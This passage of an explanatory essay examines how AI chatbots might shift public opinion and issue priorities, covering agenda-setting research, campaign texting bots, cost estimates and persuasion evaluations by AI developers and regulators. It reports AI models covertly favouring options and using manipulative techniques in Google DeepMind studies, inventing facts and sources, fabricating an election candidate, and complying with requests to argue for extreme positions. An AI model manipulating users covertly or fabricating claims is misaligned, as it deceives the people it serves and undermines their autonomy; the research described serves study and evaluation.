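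Both experiments used deliberately one-sided material, so they estimate the effect of reading a slanted answer. Estimating the effect of real search summaries also requires measuring how one-sided those summaries are. If they usually cover both benefits and harms, their effect will be much smaller than half a standard deviation and could be close to zero.

### How researchers first measured agenda-setting

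Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the founding study of agenda-setting in 1972. *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (poltextLAB, 2026) describes a review of more than fifty years of research that built on their study.

McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked which issues mattered most, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with the emphasis each issue received in the news available to those voters. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.97. But the comparison covered only a handful of issues, and it couldn't show whether news coverage had shaped voters' concerns. Journalists may have written about crime and Vietnam because their readers were already worried about them.

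Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder addressed this in 1982 by altering the news. Over several days, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched what they thought were ordinary evening broadcasts. The researchers had added stories on a particular problem for some viewers, and asked everyone before and after how important various national problems were. Among people who saw extra stories about weak national defence, that problem rose from sixth to second place out of eight. Extra stories on pollution had a similar effect. Extra stories on inflation didn't raise its importance, probably because viewers already considered it very important.

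In the same experiments, viewers who had seen more about a problem gave it more weight when they judged President Carter's overall performance, an effect political scientists call priming. Priming matters for elections because it can lower a president's rating without changing anybody's view of how he has handled any particular problem.

In 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White published a much larger test, which looked at national debate rather than a few dozen people in a viewing room. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to randomize when they published certain stories. A few outlets at a time agreed to cover a broad policy area, such as immigration. The researchers then identified two similar weeks, randomly chose one for publication, and used the other as the control.

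Americans posted more on Twitter about the policy area in the weeks when the stories ran. The increase over the week totaled about 63% of a normal day's volume, or roughly 9% a day if spread evenly. The study shows that even small outlets can affect what a country talks about. It measured public discussion, so it doesn't show that people considered the issue more important.

### When the opinion scale reads zero

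A chatbot can change which issues people consider important without changing their opinions on those issues. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that mentions pay and inflation equally often when they ask about the economy, and another 1,000 use one that nearly always mentions inflation. After a month, researchers ask both groups how much they support a higher minimum wage and what they think is the country's most important problem.

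| Outcome after a month | Balanced chatbot | Inflation-focused chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with a higher minimum wage | 48 | 48 |
| Name low pay as the most important problem | 30% | 15% |
| Name inflation | 30% | 45% |
| Name something else | 40% | 40% |

The immediate effect on opinion is zero. But suppose the party that favours the higher minimum wage gets 70% of the vote among people who name low pay, 40% among those who name inflation and 50% among the rest. In the first group it wins 0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 53% of the vote. In the second it wins 0.15 × 70 + 0.45 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 48.5%, and loses a two-party election.

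The calculation assumes that people who change their minds about the most important problem then vote like others who name it. This assumption is probably too strong, because many will stay loyal to their usual party. Still, a smaller shift of this kind would not show up on the agreement scale either.

### What is known about chatbots and the agenda

The best evidence that AI can change what people write about comes from writing assistants. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media with help from a GPT-3 assistant whose suggestions either favoured or criticised it. The critical assistant often suggested text on addiction, bullying and loneliness, and its users gave those topics more space than people who wrote alone. Users of the favourable assistant wrote more about keeping in touch with friends and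 family.

If someone saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. A topic that would otherwise appear in 10% of essays would then appear in about 31%. Counting only text that people wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise the 10% to about 15%. In interviews with 19 participants, one said they would never have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the prompts. Others who disliked a suggestion wrote a rebuttal, which kept them on the assistant's topic.

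These ratios partly reflect the person's influence on the assistant, because the assistant continues whatever the person has already written. Someone who starts on bullying will see suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. The contrast between the favourable and critical assistants is more convincing, since people didn't choose which one they used. But writing about a topic in a five-minute essay doesn't show that someone will consider it an important problem the following week.

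Evidence is scarce on whether chatbots change how important people think a topic is. *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025) studied conversational agents such as Google Assistant in a seven-day survey in the Netherlands that measured how important people considered different topics. But a voice assistant that relays the news differs from a chatbot that composes an answer to the user's own question. Bryanov's experiment with a simulated news aggregator found a stronger agenda-setting effect when the page presented its stories as an algorithm's selection of top stories from mainstream media. People may treat prominence in a chatbot's answer as a similar signal of importance, although no experiment seems to have tested this. Gauthier and colleagues' trial on X found that an algorithmic feed changed which policy areas people prioritised, but users scroll through a feed without asking for anything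 in particular.

Chatbots probably have less power over the agenda than television had, because their users choose the topic. Viewers in 1982 watched whatever the editors chose, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about rents gets an answer about rents. A chatbot has the most room to choose which issues to raise when the question is broad, such as what the election is about or what is wrong with the economy.

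A chatbot may emphasize much the same topics as other sources. During Norway's 2025 election campaign, chatbots that received ordinary questions gave issues and candidates about as much prominence as search engines and news sites did. They differed mainly in giving the major parties roughly equal attention, while news media concentrated on the largest. When the question included the user's occupation or ideology, the answers featured different issues and parties. If many people share such details, chatbots might divide the public's attention among several subjects rather than direct it all to one. For example, a nurse might read mostly about hospitals and a farmer mostly about subsidies, and each might think their topic was the main issue of the campaign.

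### An experiment with importance as the outcome

Researchers could measure this directly by combining the altered broadcasts of the 1982 study with the random timing of the 2017 study. Volunteers would use a research chatbot for two months, knowing that its answers may vary. When a volunteer asked a broad question about politics or the economy, software would randomly choose which accurate and relevant issues to cover first, then keep that choice for the volunteer's broad questions over the next few weeks. Specific questions would get ordinary answers, so someone who asked about rents would not get a paragraph on inflation.

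Participants would name the country's most important problem at the start, every week, and again a month after the study ended. An open question is better than a list, because a list reminds people of problems they had forgotten. Participants would also rate their agreement with policies on each issue, which would show whether their priorities had changed without their opinions changing. With permission, the researchers could log participants' later searches and questions to the chatbot. If people who had read about inflation later looked it up unprompted, it would be hard to attribute this to politeness or to their having guessed the study's purpose.

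The sample would need to be large but not impossibly so. For an outcome measured as a share of people, the earlier formula for 80% power becomes

*people per group ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / change²*

where p is the average share across the two groups. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in the share who name inflation takes about 1,400 people per group. A rise to 31% takes about 33,000, so a study of realistic size could still miss an effect that would matter in a close election.

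### Campaigns that want chatbots to mention them

Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes how US candidates in the 2026 elections are already trying to influence what chatbots tell voters about them. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that encourages people to stand for office, built a system called CampSight to track what chatbots write about its candidates, which in some cases was almost nothing. A candidate for the board of the Regional Transit District in the Denver area found that chatbots didn't recognise the contest and sometimes told people that the office wasn't real.

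He responded by getting profiles on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, for himself and his opponents, so that the site would list the race. Candidates don't usually publicise their rivals, but for an obscure office the larger problem may be that voters don't know the race exists. Tim Chambers, co-founder of the consultancy Dewey Digital, told Marketplace that candidates also need to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use to train models.

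These efforts show that campaigns value being mentioned, but not that a mention wins votes. Campaigns also spend heavily on yard signs and advertisements without good evidence that they work. Marketplace gives no figures on whether the chatbots' answers improved. Jordan Haines, who leads the team behind CampSight, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them, but he has an interest in that being true.

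If mentions matter, the effect is probably largest in contests like the one in Denver. A voter who asks a chatbot about a transit board may know none of the names, so being left out of the answer could remove a candidate from consideration. In a presidential election, voters already know the main candidates, and one answer can add little. An experiment on this would need to record which candidates people can name and whether they vote in the contest, since someone who has never heard of a candidate has no attitude to measure on a 0 to 100 scale.

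## How much influence does this add up to across a population?

The earlier example of national opinion multiplied the share of people who talk to a chatbot by the immediate effect and retention. A campaign also has to get people to accept an invitation to talk, and its opponents may undo part of the result:

*change in average opinion = share reached × share who engage × immediate effect × retention − what opponents' messages undo*

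People are "reached" if an invitation to talk arrives, and they "engage" if they then have the conversation.

### One firm's text messages

During the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns used chatbots to text voters. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI". A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies.

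Vector Political, a firm that runs such conversations, claims to have sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). That is about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. The firm benefits if these figures look impressive.

The table converts these figures into votes. Everything below the second row is an assumption, so the result is an illustration, not an estimate of what the firm achieved.

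| Step | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | Vendor's claim | 3,000,000 |
| Conversations | Vendor's claim | 35,000 |
| Immediate gain in votes for the candidate | Assumed 3 percentage points | 1,050 |
| Retention to election day | Assumed 40% | 420 |
| Undone by opponents' messages | Assumed one quarter | 315 |

Three percentage points is a high estimate. Lin and colleagues found a gap of that size in American voting intentions between people who had talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates, so a single chatbot probably accounted for about half of it. The 315 votes are also presumably spread over several clients. They could decide a contest only if nearly all the votes fell in one very close race.

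The conversations may also be less persuasive than those in experiments. Vector partner Marty Santalucia says in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that 10–20% of people who respond exchange ten or more texts. If only those conversations persuade anyone, the gain falls to 30–60 votes. A rival company, Convos, advises campaigns to have their bots write one sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Short messages may suit a phone, but the AI in the 2026 contest lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write shorter, slower messages.

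Santalucia also told KERA News in July that 5–10% of people respond. Both this figure and the 1.2 conversations per 100 texts could be right. If each person received six texts on average, there would be about 7 conversations per 100 people. Some people may also have replied only to ask the sender to stop. The choice of figure affects the estimated average effect on everyone the firm texted, but not the estimated number of votes, which depends on the 35,000 conversations.

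### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign with a fixed budget will compare chatbots with other ways of spending it. Chen and colleagues proposed a framework for this in 2025, based on the cost per persuaded voter:

*cost per persuaded voter = cost of exposing one person / lasting effect on that person*

In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each immediately raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. A month later, support was still about 5 points higher. The researchers used the later figure, then tried to find out what it costs to get someone to watch a video or talk to a chatbot.

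To estimate the cost of reaching people with videos, the researchers used the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. For chatbots, they ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to one. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. A second version, which offered a $1 payment, produced 102. They also calculated what it would cost to pay people on Prolific.

| Method | Cost per person exposed | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
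|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

Simon quotes the range from the published version as $48 to $75. Whether this makes chatbots a cheaper way to win votes depends heavily on how the researchers extrapolated from the survey to the real world.

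Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how large the video's effect would be if it ran as a real YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14% of the survey effect, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, because campaign messages often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate them. Using the median instead lowers the estimated cost of persuading a voter by video from $100 to about $7.

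The researchers assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its survey effect, which they acknowledge may be too high. If the effect also fell to 14% of its survey value, the cost per persuaded voter would rise to about $340–$530. That discount may be too large, since people who answer an invitation and type a reply are paying attention, while people waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be. But participants recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those from Prolific. Even if the 1% for video is right, the chatbot is cheaper only if it keeps at least half to three-quarters of its survey effect, depending on how the campaign recruits people.

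The cost per persuaded voter also depends on the price of advertising. The figure of $50 per 1,000 views came from practitioners' experience of the 2024 campaign, while Google's data gave $2.70 to $8.10. At $8.10, the video costs $16 per persuaded voter, even with the 1% assumption.

Newer models could lower the cost per persuaded voter. In the same group's 2026 experiments, a conversation raised immediate support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points instead of 13. If the same share of that effect lasted a month, the cost would fall to about $31–47.

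In all of these figures, support for a policy also counts as a vote. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to favour cheaper tuition for illegal immigrants, but she may still vote for a candidate who opposes it. Winning an actual vote should cost more by either method.

Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots are harder to use on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would gain only about 5,500 new supporters. On Meta, 102 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation (1.2%) wrote at least one message. The texting firm claimed a similar rate, but its figure counts texts rather than people. The researchers estimate that the campaign would gain 57,000 supporters if 130 million adults saw the invitation. They say this may be an upper limit because a university ran the advertisements, and research on survey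 recruitment finds that universities tend to get higher response rates than other sponsors.

The researchers estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters, or 0.05% of those who see the advertisement. The figure for the Meta invitation is 0.04%, so the two methods are about equally effective per viewer under their assumptions. Chatbots are limited by how few viewers accept the invitation.

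### Why reach usually matters more than skill

An essay from December 2025, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, generalizes this point. The total impact of a message is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect per person. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones. An average message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more impact than a very persuasive one with a typical audience.

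The experiments on chatbots fit this pattern. In the 2026 contest, the AI's effect of about 13 points was less than three times that of ordinary people recruited online. Raising the share of adults who talk to a chatbot from 1% to 50%, as in the earlier example, multiplies the total effect by fifty.

The same reasoning applies to a common comparison between chatbots and advertisements. David Rand told Marketplace that the effects in the election study were "maybe three to four times bigger" than those of a standard political ad. Suppose 100 people see an ad, while another 100 are invited to chat and 1.2 of them accept. If a conversation is 3.5 times as effective as an ad, the invitations have about 4% of the ad's total effect. This assumes people watch the ad as attentively as they would in a survey. If they mostly ignore it, as the 1% assumption in the cost framework implies, the invitations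 do better.

In their discussion of the contest, Hackenburg and colleagues accept the argument about exposure. They add that it may be harder for AI to reach people, because platforms control access with identity checks and are likely to tighten these checks as AI becomes more powerful.

However, the essay compares pieces of content that compete for an audience, and some chatbots already have one. The company behind a popular assistant doesn't have to buy attention for each answer. A persuasive model gives a campaign little influence if nobody uses it, but an assistant with millions of users could have a large total effect even if it leans only slightly.

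### The case for doubting large effects

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He accepts that AI has made persuasion extremely cheap in theory, because a campaign no longer needs many people to deliver it. But the cost of writing a message was never the main obstacle, and a campaign that can produce a million excellent conversations for almost nothing still has to find a million people who want to talk.

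In the 2024 elections, Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate in Ohio, used an AI system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. He said in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* that nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice introduce itself as an AI volunteer. Better arguments could not have helped, since almost nobody stayed on the line long enough to hear them.

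Tadepalli adds that experiments make persuasion unusually easy in other ways. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. The AI can also write long, coherent paragraphs. Door-to-door canvassers and social media accounts have few of these advantages.

He also looks for signs of AI persuasion in foreign propaganda. In its first report on operations that used its models, OpenAI described five, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that making text easier to produce doesn't by itself attract an audience. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because these operations failed before they had much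 chance to persuade anyone, and a successful one might have been harder to find.

Linch (2026) reaches a similar judgement in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Although current AI beats professionals in experiments, he places it between the median person and the median professional in persuasion broadly defined, because he gives more weight to how little it seems to affect the world. He acknowledges that this impression could be wrong, but it covers relationships and mass communication, which the experiments leave out.

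Older research on campaigns supports the sceptics. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by methods such as mail, telephone and canvassing. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was about zero. Political messages that persuade people in surveys therefore often have little effect in an actual campaign, where voters ignore many of them, already know which party they support and hear plenty from the other side.

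Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. The first occurred when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to identify persuadable voters. The second occurred when campaigns contacted people long before the election and measured the effect immediately, but that effect later faded. Most chatbot experiments resemble the second exception because they measure opinion within minutes.

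The earlier experiments found no effect from leaflets, calls and short visits, but chatbots may still have one, because texting with a chatbot for half an hour is quite different from glancing at a leaflet. Kalla's eight-week experiment is more relevant, and it found a much smaller effect from covert persuasion during ordinary use than from one assigned conversation.

### What the 2026 midterms can show

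Tadepalli considered the November 2026 midterms the obvious place to look for AI persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and Republicans lost heavily. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbot. He argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

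This counts against the idea that AI gave its heaviest users a large, decisive advantage. But an election result doesn't measure AI's effect, because nobody knows how the election would have gone without it. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

The advertisements also test a different kind of persuasion, because viewers can't question an AI-made video or ask it for evidence. If AI mainly made the videos cheaper, there was little reason to expect them to win more votes than ordinary ones.

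Chatbots that text voters are more like the ones in the experiments, but their expected effect on an election is too small to detect. Suppose a campaign texts every voter in a district, 1.7% respond, the conversations raise support for its candidate by 3 percentage points among those who respond, and 40% of that effect lasts. The candidate's share of the vote rises by 0.02 percentage points. The polling error was about 200 times as large, so the result would have looked the same whether the conversations worked as well as they do in experiments or not at all.

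The polling argument also leaves out opinion changes that happened before the polls were taken. If voters had been asking chatbots about politics for a year and the answers had shifted their views, the polls would already have included that shift, so it would not have made the final result differ from the polls.

Campaigns could run a proper test, but randomly choosing whom to text would be a poor way to do it. With 1.2% of people engaging and an effect of 5 percentage points on those who do, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.06 points. For 80% power, the usual formula gives

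*15.7 × 0.25 / 0.0006² ≈ 11 million people per group.*

A better design would text everyone and randomly assign only the people who reply. Half would talk to the persuasive chatbot, and half to one that answers questions about where and when to vote. With the same 5-point effect, each group would need about 1,600 people who answer a later survey. If one in ten answered that survey, the 35,000 conversations that Vector claims would be just enough. This would measure how well persuasion works on voters who choose to reply, whom survey experiments can't identify. Researchers could then multiply that effect by the share who reply to estimate the average effect across everyone texted.

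### When people come to the chatbot

The sceptics' case applies to campaigns that have to find an audience. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and they start most of the conversations themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six major services in March 2025. Some of these people ask about candidates and policies, so no campaign needs to pay $3 to get their attention.

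A slant in a popular model could therefore matter more than a persuasive chatbot that a campaign controls. Suppose 30% of voters ask one model about an election, and its slant makes them 1 percentage point more likely to vote for one party. That party's share of the total vote would rise by 0.3 points, about 15 times the effect of texting everyone in the earlier example, even though each conversation persuades less.

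The direction of the slant matters because opposite effects cancel out. If a model's answers change each of a million users' probability of voting for a party by 0.2 percentage points, in a random direction for each person, the changes almost cancel and the typical net effect is about 2 votes. If all the answers favor the party, it gains 2,000 votes. A million human canvassers would also have biases, but they wouldn't all have the same bias.

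Factual mistakes can spread in the same way. Marketplace describes a chatbot that invented a candidate in a Scottish election and gave the wrong district for a voter's address. A model may repeat such a mistake to many people who ask a similar question, whereas a volunteer who makes it misleads only a few.

Small shifts can also decide elections. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. A shift of 0.3 percentage points there would have moved about 18,000 votes. But such close results are rare, and nobody knows beforehand where they will happen. If one party's margins in the 435 House races were spread evenly between a 50-point loss and a 50-point win, a 0.3-point shift from one party to the other would change each margin by 0.6 points and flip two or three seats. The true number is probably lower, because many districts are safe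 for one party. Even so, two or three seats can decide control of a nearly evenly divided House.

This case depends on the assumed 1 percentage point, which no experiment has measured. Experiments on slanted answers have found modest immediate effects, mostly on opinions, and most of them slanted the answers deliberately. Popular models may not all lean the same way, and an assistant that adapts to each user's politics may push voters apart rather than all in one direction.

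The net effect also depends on what people would have done otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that researchers need to know whether AI persuasion replaces other persuasion or adds to it. If a man asks a chatbot about taxes instead of watching a partisan television programme, the net effect on him is the difference between the chatbot's influence and the programme's. A chatbot with a mild conservative lean could leave him less conservative than he would otherwise have been, if the programme would have moved him further right. If many people make this switch, a slanted chatbot might even make public opinion less one-sided.

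### What assigning individuals cannot measure

A randomized experiment measures how a conversation with a language model affects one person while the rest of society stays the same. The effect on a population is the difference between a society in which many people have such conversations and one in which nobody does. The two effects can differ even if the experiment is flawless.

People may pass arguments on. Suppose a conversation moves a woman by 10 points, she moves two friends by 2 points each, and those friends influence others at the same rate. Together, their opinions change by

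*10 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points.*

An experiment that surveys only her would record 10. If some of her friends are in the control group, it would record less, because the control group's opinions would shift too. If her friends instead talk her out of her new view, a survey taken right after she changed her mind would overstate the effect.

Competing campaigns can also cancel out each other's gains. Suppose each of two campaigns could gain 300 votes with a chatbot. If both use one and reach similar voters, the election result doesn't change. An experiment by either campaign would still correctly show a gain of 300, because the rival's chatbot talks to people in both the treatment and control groups. Each campaign therefore has a reason to keep paying for its chatbot. The gains won't cancel if one side adopts the technology faster, and experts told KERA News that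 Republicans were adapting to AI faster than Democrats.

Even equal competition can change what voters know. A voter who has talked to both chatbots may end at her original rating but understand each side's case better, or she may end there believing many false claims from both.

Chatbots can also influence politicians. The texting systems record what voters care about, and campaigns use this to shape their later messages. If thousands of replies mention rent, a candidate may start talking about rent in speeches, which also reach people who ignored the texts. An experiment on individuals would not detect this effect because the treatment and control groups hear the same speeches. News coverage can have a similar effect if journalists respond to campaign messages, or if reports about AI texting make voters suspicious of every message they receive.

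Researchers can capture more of this by randomly assigning whole districts. Friends often live in the same district, and a local candidate's speeches are part of what happens there. But there are far fewer districts than voters. With 200 congressional districts in each group, and results that typically vary by 5 points for other reasons, the standard error would be

*√(5²/200 + 5²/200) = 0.5 points,*

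and the experiment would reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 points or more. It would miss the 0.3 points in the example of a slanted model. Assigning small neighbourhoods instead would give a more precise estimate, but more conversations between friends would then cross the boundary between the two groups.

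## What do AI developers and regulators test for?

How much a chatbot influences a population depends on who uses it and for what. Developers can't observe this before they decide whether to release a model, so they have mostly tested what it can do in a single conversation or with a single piece of text.

### Two early tests

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a study in which 3,832 people rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words supporting it, and immediately rated it again. The 56 claims covered subjects on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, wrote arguments about as persuasive as those written by people. The most persuasive arguments overall came from a prompt that let the models invent facts and sources.

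The study's control condition was weak because it used indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Participants' ratings hardly changed after they read arguments against these facts, but people who are certain of a fact will give the same answer twice anyway. The control therefore doesn't measure how far ratings of unfamiliar policies would have drifted without an argument.

OpenAI's best-known persuasion test from that period measured how persuasive replies seemed to human raters, not whether they changed anyone's opinion. The company took posts from r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers ran their covert experiment, and had its models write replies. Raters then scored these replies and ones from real users. The result was the chance that a random model reply would score higher than a random human one, which was roughly 80–90% for o1. Because this only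 ranks models relative to forum users, a model could outscore nearly all of them and still persuade very few people if most replies on the forum change nobody's mind.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion scores were once a formal part of OpenAI's release decisions. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The framework rated each risk from low to critical, and OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high after safeguards. A model would have rated critical for persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

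In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of capabilities it tracks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, without saying which ones, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It now relies on its published rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

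Gradual influence on opinion fits these criteria badly. Even if a slanted chatbot decided an election, that wouldn't count as severe harm unless deaths or enormous losses followed, and a slow change in opinion is not immediate. This is a coherent reason to leave persuasion out of a framework about catastrophes, but it is not evidence that the influence is small.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but says this doesn't excuse OpenAI. OpenAI's framework also has a second list, of research categories, for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Persuasion isn't on that list either, and OpenAI gives no separate reason for leaving it out.

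The change also means that the framework no longer commits OpenAI to publishing test results for persuasion, since that commitment covers only tracked categories at major releases.

Manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under European and Californian rules. The framework covers four risks, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI takes to include influence operations and election interference. OpenAI defines capability tiers and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be for the other three risks, but does neither for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than testing models beforehand.

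### Google's threshold and the experiments behind it

Google, by contrast, announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI's change, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm.

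Google runs early-warning tests before a new frontier model's first release. If the results pass an alert threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close the model is to the dangerous level. A model that reaches that level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release. Google also has a lower level for less extreme risks from weapons and from models that might evade human control, but it has none for manipulation. It describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory. The framework doesn't put a number on the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell from it how large an effect would trigger further action.

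The published tests behind the threshold are nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They covered public policy, investment and health. In the investment task, participants divided a hypothetical $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one. They then discussed the choice for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly favoured one fund, and divided the money again. Afterwards they could stake a small bonus on their choice. The control group instead read cards that favoured one fund.

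The researchers report odds ratios rather than points. Suppose 20% of the people who read the cards switch sides, and 33% of those who talk to the model do. The odds of switching are 1 to 4 for the cards and about 1 to 2 for the model, so the odds ratio is about 2. Like any count of people who switch sides, this measure doesn't show how far they move.

Comparing the chatbot with one-sided cards suits Google's purpose because the framework counts only the harm a model adds relative to a world without generative AI. In that world, a manipulator could still hand out one-sided leaflets.

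The model did best against the cards on investments and worst on health. In one health comparison, people who talked to a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries. A model that passes this test on one topic in one country might therefore fail it on another topic or in another country.

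King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google bases its tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these evaluations. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation as one of four main risk areas. King describes the materials as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but warns that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The warning deserves more weight than the description, because participants had one session and the researchers describe no later survey. The funds and food supplements were also fictional, since deliberately causing real harm would have been unethical.

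### Cheaper substitutes for people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive. If ratings vary as much as in the earlier examples, an experiment needs about 3,500 people per model to show that a new model moves opinion 1 point further than the last one, even after adjusting for first ratings. OpenAI says it favours automated tests partly because it now releases models more often. Developers and researchers have tried three kinds of automated test for persuasion.

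One approach is to have a language model judge the arguments. Anthropic tried to automate its 2024 study this way, asking models to assess how far arguments shifted views, but the scores "did not correlate well" with human judgements. It suggested that models may favour their own writing or agree too readily with whatever they read. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had more success with a narrower task in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* Their models identified the stronger side in online debates, and predicted people's stances, about as well as humans did. But predicting which of two arguments people prefer is easier than predicting how far either will shift their views.

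A second approach is to have a model play the person being persuaded. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and another plays someone with money to give away. The score is how often the second model pays, which is weak evidence about people unless they give in to the same tactics. Simulation can also misrepresent how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often in simulated conversations about public policy than in conversations with real participants. This was probably because the simulated users behaved differently.

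The third kind of test measures whether a model will try to persuade when asked. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for harmful positions, including on radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even though the researchers didn't try to bypass its safeguards. The test is useful because a model that refuses can't persuade anyone in that conversation. But it doesn't measure how persuasive a model is, and it can't detect a slant that nobody prompted.

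Counting manipulative techniques has the same weakness. In DeepMind's conversations, appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning other groups correlated with more change in belief. These correlations don't establish causation. The model may have used appeals to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting, which would make them look ineffective even if they helped.

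A substitute for human testing would be more trustworthy if its scores matched measured opinion change across many models. Even with human results for 15 chatbot versions, a correlation of 0.8 with a model judge's scores would have a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.93, so showing a close match would take more human data than that. The comparison would also need to be repeated as models changed, because a judge that ranks old models correctly may be wrong about a new style of argument.

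### What governments test and require

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has gone further than the developers in tracking people over time. Its researchers helped run the British experiments of 2025, the 2026 contest with human persuaders and the four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots, described earlier. The first two included surveys a month or more after the conversation. The institute isn't a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model.

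The European Union has binding rules, but they concern harm rather than changes in opinion. Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A 9-point shift on a survey about the minimum wage would not meet that standard.

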